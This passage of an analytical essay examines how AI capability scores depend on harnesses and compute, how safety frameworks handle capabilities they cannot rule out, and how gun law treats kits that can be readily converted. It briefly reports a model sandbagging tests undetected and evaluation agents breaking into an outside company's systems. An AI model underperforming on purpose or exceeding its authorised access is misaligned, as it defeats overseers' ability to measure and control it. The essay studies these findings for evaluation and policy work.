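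A model's test score is a lower bound on what it can do, because failing a task doesn't prove that the model can't do it. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, another prompt or twice the time might bring the total to 60, but the first 40 would still count (provided the model hadn't memorised the answers). Harding and Sharadin treat prompts, tools and time as background conditions, so on their account a success that depends on a better prompt, better tools or more time is still the original model's.

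### From better prompts to better harnesses

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare such improvements. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general knowledge quiz may not be equally impressive, so they converted each gain into the extra training that would have produced it. To find this *compute-equivalent gain*:

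1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation *C*, and measure how well it performs with the new technique.
2. Estimate *C′*, the computation needed to train a similar model that performs equally well without the technique.
3. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Toolformer was a small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. The tools therefore improved its results on those tests by at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

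| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Put a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Ask the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times as much |
| Supply tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on several tests | No increase |
| Generate 100 answers and let a second program pick the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times as much |

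The last two techniques also needed a little fine-tuning, which cost about 0.1 percent of the original training or less.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The measure can also mislead because it compares a tool such as a calculator, which helps with little besides arithmetic, to more training, which tends to help with everything. The figures are now mostly of historical interest because developers have since trained models to reason before they answer and to use tools. Ordinary products therefore include some of what counted as an improvement in 2023.

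The choice of harness still affects how well recent models score. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three harnesses on questions that required them to browse the web and read files. One harness was a simple loop in which the model acted, looked at the result and acted again. The other two made the model plan first, and one of them also made it review its progress. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best harness than with the worst, while the difference for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this.

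The harness alone probably contributed less than 28 points. That figure excludes runs that hit a software fault, and the gap falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple loop, which did worst, also had different tools from the other two.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general reasoning, published a clearer example in September 2026. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win in as few actions as possible. People can solve all the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores from the same day for OpenAI's leading model, 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other.

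The harnesses differ in what they keep from earlier moves. ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes the model writes. The second harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the earlier part of the record when it grows too long, a process developers call *compaction*. The table gives the score and approximate total cost of the run at four settings of "effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

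| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's memory features | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The second harness adds 36 points when both runs use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort. With OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best score on the standard harness by 34 points and cost less to run. Preserved reasoning presumably contributed little to that result, so compaction may account for much of it.

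OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model also could no longer see its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both memory features on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

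On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under *some* background conditions, so the 99.9 percent score is the one that reflects Astra's capability. A harness that records what the model has already worked out doesn't play the game for it. The model would deserve little credit if the harness contained a program for solving these particular games. ARC Prize also tried a third harness in which Astra could write and run its own code, and it describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

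People with different purposes need different scores. A customer who uses the settings OpenAI recommends gets something like the system that scored 99.9 percent, while one whose software discards the model's reasoning may get something closer to 62.7 percent. A government worried about what people could do with Astra should look at the higher score. Someone comparing Astra with another company's model should use the lower one, since the standard harness is the same for all models. ARC Prize also keeps that harness because it thinks a future system with fully general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

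OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the model's 99.9 percent score. Many reports then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage did so too. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra. That is still an enormous improvement, but the other 37 points came from changing the harness and the effort setting.

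### More computation for each task

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers mostly from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. They raised the token limits far above the usual levels and also let models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from each change, in percentage points.

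| Test | Usual limit | Raised limit | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
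| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

More tokens made little difference on the software tests, where the usual limits were already high, or in medicine, even though the usual limit there was low. The result for advanced mathematics is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

The gains from repeated answers should be interpreted carefully, because a model got credit if *any* of its answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each one was correct, but only 9 without it. Even the 9-point gain depends on someone being able to pick out the right answer afterwards. An intruder can tell whether an attack has worked, but a person who asks a model about unfamiliar chemistry may not know which of five answers to believe.

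Extra computation seems to matter most for long tasks and new models, which worry governments most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens a model needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A model's *time horizon* here is the length of cyber task, in human working time, that it completes 80 percent of the time. For the best current models, this rose from about 2 hours to 14 when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. Results from the lower limit alone would therefore have understated both the models' capabilities and their rate of improvement.

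AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, makes a similar point in a survey of ways to measure ability. One score at a reasonable budget is enough if the curve soon flattens, but if it is still rising when the test ends, the score depends on the budget at which the testers happened to stop.

A curve also helps to show who could use a capability. METR describes a measure that divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $5 and works one time in 50, a success costs $250 on average, which a student might be able to afford. This assumes that the user can recognise a success and that nothing stops them from trying again. At $5,000 per attempt, the same success rate would raise the average to $250,000, which a government could pay but most individuals could not.

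Testing at very high budgets is expensive, so researchers want to predict the results from smaller runs. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs, each cut off at a million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But new models solved tasks that older ones could not, and these new successes were hard to predict.

### What academic papers leave out

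Much published research gives readers no way to judge the elicitation gap. The September 2026 revision of *Frontier Lag*, an audit first published that May, covers 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Only 21 percent of full papers on models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on, and only 18 percent of full papers gave the date of the tests. Yet the audit estimates that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

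The audit also found that the typical paper tested a model well behind the best available at the time. The median gap was about 10 points on an index of general capability on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. That is somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. But most papers did not give the dates of their tests, so the audit had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.5 points.

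This shortfall comes from testing an older or cheaper model rather than from testing a model badly, so it is not an elicitation gap. Both problems can lead a reader to underestimate what current systems can do. The audit did not repeat any of the experiments, so it doesn't establish how many conclusions would change with a better model or a better test.

### What a beginner can do with a model

A high score usually shows what a model can do for testers who know the subject and are practised at writing prompts. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious users vary in technical skill, how well they can judge a model's answers, and how much computation they can afford. A model may therefore have a capability that a particular user can't get out of it.

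In biology, there seems to be a large difference between what a model can do and what a user can do with its help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also help beginners do the work by hand.

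The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions. The core tasks were, in order, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

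Four participants with access to models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The models may still have helped a little. Of the participants with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Participants with models also tended to get further through each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

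The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it was too small to rule out that the models made a difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish the core sequence. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some participants had trouble getting useful help. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task, and Ouagrham-Gormley has argued that a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. Two in five of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. But growing cells was easier than the researchers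 had expected, even without a model, so tacit knowledge was a smaller obstacle there than they had assumed.

The trial was in some ways more favourable to beginners than real life. The models ran without the filters that block dangerous requests, the laboratory was already equipped, and the researchers had simplified some tasks. In other ways, the trial probably understates what people could do now. The participants had only four hours of training in using models and could not study the tasks outside their sessions. The models also date from mid-2025, more than a year before the leading systems of autumn 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

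### Two opposite errors

The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber tests, is a practice network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into completely. No model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen every model fail, and might have reported that none could do it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by researchers at AISI, warns that a success rate on its own gives no indication of what more engineering would achieve.

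But it would also have been wrong to assume that every model would succeed with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones well before the limit of 100 million tokens. A lower bound doesn't show how far a model's real ability exceeds its score, and sometimes the difference is very small.

Sceptics had suggested that METR's simple harnesses must understate what models can do, because companies have put so much work into their own programming harnesses. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's harness and GPT-5 with OpenAI's, and found that neither model did significantly better than it had with METR's. For Opus 4.5, quadrupling the token budget barely changed the result. The company harnesses may not have helped because they are built for people who check in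 on the work, while the models in these tests worked alone. Anyone who had already raised METR's figures to allow for better harnesses would have credited both models with an ability that nobody has demonstrated.

A model might also need a harness that nobody has written yet. If it would reliably succeed with one, it may already have the capability on Harding and Sharadin's definition, but nobody can use it yet. For users this is latent capacity, and conversion means writing the harness. Writing it could take an afternoon or a year, and the harness might not work.

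## How AI safety frameworks treat capabilities they cannot rule out

Developers have to choose safeguards for a new model before anyone knows what it could do with a better harness or another round of training. Many leading companies make these decisions under a *safety framework*, a published policy that sets *capability thresholds*. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer applies stronger safeguards. When testing doesn't establish whether a model has passed a threshold, the developer may make a *precautionary designation*, which means treating the model as if it has.

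A precautionary designation is a decision about how to treat a model when developers can't rule out a dangerous capability. It doesn't establish whether the model has that capability, but the model may then carry the same label as one that has demonstrated it.

### Anthropic's margins of 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, and placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would belong at ASL-3 if it could substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. It would also belong there if it met either condition only after further work that cost less than 1 percent as much as its training. That work might include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools or a better harness.

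Anthropic's definition therefore covered models that could gain a dangerous capability through fine-tuning below a set cost, as well as models that already had one. If a model cost $100 million to train and $500,000 of fine-tuning would make it dangerous, it counted as an ASL-3 model, although on Harding and Sharadin's account the original model would lack the capability. Anthropic counted such models because someone might steal one and fine-tune it. It also thought a thief could almost certainly remove a model's refusal training for less than 1 percent of the training cost, so refusals did not count in the model's favour.

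A model that refuses every harmful request was the hardest case for theories of ability. Anthropic stipulated an answer for the purpose of deciding how well to guard the model's parameters. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, it would instead ask whether experts could get dangerous help from the model while its refusals and misuse detection were working. Anthropic could therefore judge a model safe enough to offer to customers even if it would be too dangerous to let anyone steal it.

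Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, roughly the amount of computation a model would have taken to train if training methods had not improved. A test should therefore give its warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. Staff would repeat the tests whenever effective compute had quadrupled, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

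Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of training, the test is meant to give a warning from 10 units, and models are retested each time training increases fourfold. A model that passes just below 10 units is next tested just below 40, and the test gives a warning. Training could then increase by half before reaching 60. But if the testers have misjudged the test's difficulty and it gives no warning until 30 units, a model could pass just below 30 and reach almost 120, twice the dangerous level, before its next test.

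A year later Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to provide the sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it dropped both the 1 percent figure and the sixfold buffer. Staff instead had to match the effort likely adversaries would make and estimate informally how much further training and research would add. They now had six months instead of three to catch later improvements.

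The old figures were more precise than the science justified, but they gave outsiders something to check. Anthropic could report a shortfall in its buffer only because it had committed to a number.

### What current frameworks ask

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with three other documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. The fourth document is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

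| Framework | What triggers stricter safeguards | Elicitation and resources | Allowance for error or later improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, and automated research | No tests fixed in advance; assumed users range from people with basic technical training to well-funded teams | No fixed buffer; a new risk report every three to six months |
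| OpenAI | High before release, Critical during development too | For Critical cyber capability, the right tools and access, with no person guiding each step | Precautionary designations |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Early-warning tests and a wider analysis of capabilities | Safeguards begin before a model reaches a level |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers that each company defines in terms of capabilities | Up-to-date elicitation that at least matches what likely misusers could manage | A safety margin, whose size the company chooses and justifies |

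Whether a model crosses either of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depends heavily on the assumed user. The first threshold covers weapons that people already know how to make. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The second covers new weapons, and the assumed user is a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. A model crosses it if it could replace a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred in the world.

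A model could cross the second threshold without crossing the first, because a strong team may be able to use advice that a beginner can't follow. A test with beginners, like the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, therefore provides little evidence about new weapons.

Anthropic has built uncertainty into the definitions of its other two thresholds. The sabotage threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Such a system crosses the threshold if it could *plausibly* carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Nobody has to show that it could, so the definition is close to "not ruled out".

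Anthropic's threshold for automated research is crossed if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier pace, with automation as a plausible major cause, so the company could declare the threshold crossed based on a forecast. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026 and admits that it has been hard to make usable.

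Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, because they often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover the companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. But Stelling and colleagues' point that dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly, before safeguards are ready, is a good argument for safety margins.

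### Precautionary designations in biology and cyber security

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to stay under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stricter ones. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough from the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so it applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

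Anthropic (2026) later described being in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, developers have released more powerful models.

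OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber capability, again as a precaution.

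Anthropic handled a later case differently. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It did not designate the model as past the threshold, but it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Readers could see what Anthropic believed about the model, how unsure it was, and what precaution it had taken.

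### What changed between two statements about Astra

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra show a developer moving from "not excluded" to "shown" in less than a month. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cyber security if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find *zero-days*, flaws that a software's makers don't yet know about, and write working attacks on them. It must be able to do this for flaws of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
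- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's wording | Published basis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "cannot rule out" Critical | Preliminary internal tests and experts' assessments, with no scores |
| 18 August | "may meet" the Critical threshold | Described as "preliminary evidence" |
| 1 September | "meets" the Critical threshold | Test results, zero-days, and working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system |

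The first statement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), followed a few days of testing. Astra had done well enough that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level. This was a claim about what OpenAI knew, so it would have been true whether or not Astra had the capability.

By September OpenAI had more evidence, but some of what it published in *Path to Astra* (2026) is weaker than it looks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but that test starts from known flaws, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find new ones. OpenAI was also worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On that test, Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing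 far less text.

During that test Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an attack. This is much better evidence, because a model can't have memorised flaws that nobody has published. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser's safety restrictions and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

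In August, OpenAI inferred from Astra's general performance that it might be able to do such things, and in September it had examples of Astra doing them. The change is like going from finding a uranium enrichment plant to finding a finished nuclear weapon.

These examples still don't fully match the definition. OpenAI described attacks on one browser and one operating system, while the first condition requires *many* critical systems. It also requires that the model work without human intervention, and OpenAI did not explain how much the experts did in the assessments they led. Its summary used the looser phrase "without a person guiding each step". Based on the evidence in that announcement, Astra had clearly demonstrated a dangerous capability, but concluding that the capability was Critical required some judgment. OpenAI may have had further evidence.

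Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, supports both parts of that description. It reports tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found and exploited several zero-days and did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. A model could attack many systems and still fail against the hardest, so these failures don't refute OpenAI's "Critical" designation, but they do show that the designation doesn't mean a model can break into anything.

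OpenAI ran its published tests of Astra with the wider access it gives to approved defenders. Its usual product blocks much of this work, so the label also doesn't describe what an ordinary customer can get from Astra. The model still has the general ability, as any model behind a filter does.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, though this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. This could make it harder to rule capabilities out in future, because a low score is weaker evidence that an ability is absent if the model can hide that ability. The finding doesn't cast doubt on the attacks that Astra carried out, because a model can't fake a working attack by trying less hard.

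### A law that infers capability from computation

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models without requiring evidence from tests. Article 51 applies to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must then assess and reduce the model's *systemic risks*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm.

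A provider can contest this under Article 52 by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It can make this argument when it notifies the European Commission, which it has to do within two weeks of reaching the limit or learning that it will. The provider has to support the argument well enough, or the Commission can reject it.

Here a law infers a capability from one of the means of acquiring it. The amount of training computation is some evidence of capability, since developers have generally made models more capable by using more of it. But a developer can use a great deal of computation and still produce a disappointing model, and a model below the limit may make up the difference with tools. If the tools were worth a 20-fold increase in training computation, as Toolformer's were on some tests, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup>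 operations could match one without tools trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission can designate a model below the limit if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities.

The presumption will also be wrong more often over time unless the Commission uses its power to raise the limit. The definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, and as those improve, a model trained with just over 10<sup>25</sup> operations becomes less and less likely to match them.

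The computation threshold is still useful because, before training begins, a company can work out how much computation it will use, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation needs a model to test. An early, approximate signal may be more useful here than an accurate one that arrives after release. The law also makes it fairly clear that the capability is presumed, and a reader who knows this won't assume that somebody has tested the model.

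### One label for "shown" and "not excluded"

If a developer says only that it rates a model High, or that the model has ASL-3 safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether the model demonstrated a dangerous capability or the testers couldn't rule one out. Critics can fairly object that these are different findings, because a demonstration is evidence that the capability exists, while a failure to rule it out may result from weak tests as easily as from a strong model.

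When developers made the 2025 designations, they claimed only that they could not rule out that their models could help novices make biological weapons. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not find a significant result, but it was too small to rule this out either. Someone who thought the designations meant "shown to help novices make biological weapons" could mistake the trial's result for a refutation.

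Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It reported that its doubts about whether its models had crossed one weakened its case. A company can reasonably take precautions against a danger that is only possible, but it is harder to ask a government to legislate against one, particularly when the company can't say how likely the danger is.

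In their detailed documents, developers usually distinguish between finding that a model has a capability and being unable to rule it out. The GPT-6 Astra card states that the model "meets" the Critical threshold, and its account of events in August states that OpenAI had determined the model "might reach" that level. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it called the model's designation precautionary. Anthropic stated both its conclusion and its doubts about Opus 4.6.

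The distinction is easier to lose in later summaries. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". A reader can't tell from that sentence which models had shown the capability and which OpenAI had treated as High as a precaution. The American estimate on Iraq lost its caveats in a similar way, though OpenAI's case is much milder.

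Developers argue that adding a safeguard too late is worse than adding it too early. Google DeepMind says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as part of its normal development work. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a model passed the next safety level during training, before the safeguards were ready, staff would immediately lock down access to its parameters, and executives would consider deleting them. Deleting them would not help if someone had already stolen a copy.

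Early safeguards also use computation and disrupt work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computation as the work it monitored. On 18 August OpenAI still had a significant number of tasks involving Astra on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. The designation was only partly responsible for these delays, because OpenAI was also tightening its controls after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. OpenAI also expected the released model's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security.

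The reply holds up well in Astra's case. OpenAI began to apply the stricter controls 25 days before it announced that the model was Critical. If it had waited for that conclusion, staff would have spent most of August training and testing, under weaker security, a model that could attack well-protected systems. But this is only one case, and it favours the developers because the suspicion turned out to be justified. Anthropic still described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous after its models had been under ASL-3 safeguards for nine months.

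The reply also doesn't answer the criticism. It justifies applying the same safeguards to a suspected capability as to a demonstrated one, but a developer could do that and still state prominently which of the two it had found. OpenAI did both between 7 August and 1 September, and nothing suggests that this weakened its safeguards.

There is a better argument for requiring the same safeguards whether a developer has confirmed a dangerous capability or merely failed to rule it out. If the second case brought lighter safeguards, the developer would have a reason not to look for proof. Equal safeguards remove that incentive, but they also give the developer less reason to settle the question, since a positive finding would change little and a negative one is hard to establish. Outsiders would then have to rely on the developer's curiosity or on other people's tests.

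These distinctions are beginning to matter in law. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code, and it still relies on the Preparedness Framework to define the most serious risks. If that framework requires safeguards for a model that *reaches* a threshold, a regulator may have to decide whether a company violated its framework by adding no safeguards when it could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold.

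## Standards that separate capacity from possession

American judges have had to decide when an unfinished gun counts as a gun under laws that can send violators to prison. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires people who make or sell guns to hold a licence, mark each gun with a serial number, keep records and run background checks on buyers. Congress applied these duties to weapons that fire and to those that "may readily be converted" to fire, so a weapon that can't yet shoot can legally be a firearm.

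### Pistols in kit form

Some companies sell kits of parts that buyers assemble into pistols at home. Some sellers held that the kits were not firearms, so they sold them without serial numbers or background checks. Police forces sent the federal government about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and over 19,000 in 2021.

A 2022 rule from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) treats a kit as a firearm if someone can readily turn it into one. According to Crump's *ATF Set to Introduce New Frames and Receivers Rule* (2026), the agency defines "readily" as a process that is fairly or reasonably efficient, quick and easy. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) lists the eight factors that officials weigh: time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, the availability of parts, the scope of the work and its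 feasibility.

Gun makers and hobbyists challenged the rule before it took effect, arguing that the Act doesn't cover any kit, however complete. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion cited the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every part of a semi-automatic pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

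Gorsuch had to show that the kit was a "weapon" and that someone could readily convert it to fire bullets. He argued that the kit could be called a weapon because people often name manufactured things by their intended function, even before the things are finished. Someone who buys a table from IKEA will call it a table, though it still needs hours of assembly. On conversion, he noted that the Act lists starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events, as weapons. A person with no special knowledge can make a starter gun fire bullets in less than an hour. The kit took no more time, skill or equipment to convert, so he concluded that it qualified too.

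The comparison with the starter gun is a stronger argument than the one with the table, because Congress chose the starter gun as an example. If guests ask whether there is a table to eat at tonight, a host whose table is still in its box would mislead them by saying yes. The unassembled table can be called a table because of its purpose, but the guests want to know what they can use now. The decision settles how the law classifies the kit, and nobody in the case thought the kit could fire a shot as sold.

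The challengers' best argument was that Congress had mentioned "any combination of parts" when it defined bombs and silencers, but not when it defined guns. Gorsuch accepted that the definition of a gun was narrower, but said this didn't show how much narrower. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the majority had rewritten the statute. He pointed to other laws that make sense only for working guns, such as a requirement to unload firearms before transporting them. The majority replied that Congress also classes silencers as firearms, even though they can't be unloaded.

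Treating the kit as a gun is a sensible precaution. A buyer can finish the pistol at home in 21 minutes without anyone else knowing, so the sale is the last chance to check who the buyer is. A background check that had to wait for a working gun would come too late. In the terms used earlier, conversion is much quicker than detection and response. The precaution would be just as sensible if the Act had called the kit something else.

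### Where "readily" stops

Gorsuch admitted that his reasoning had limits. He compared the problem to the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, where nobody can say which grain's removal means it is no longer a heap. Few people would call a pile of unfinished logs a table. Some kits lack essential parts or need rare skills and machinery, and the Court left those for later cases.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the majority but worried about people who misjudge where the line falls. He wrote that the line was "not entirely clear", and the penalties include imprisonment. He was somewhat reassured that, for most of these duties, the government must prove that a defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. But for background checks, it generally needs to prove only that the defendant knew the facts.

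In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the definitions were too vague to enforce. According to Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, O'Connor objected that the eight factors were not a complete list and that the agency had given no firm threshold for weighing them, which left the test to "guesswork and intuition". He also held that the rule violated the constitutional right to bear arms. His order protects only the company and the gun-rights group that sued, and covers only four products. It does not overturn the Supreme Court's decision, which was about whether the Act authorised the rule.

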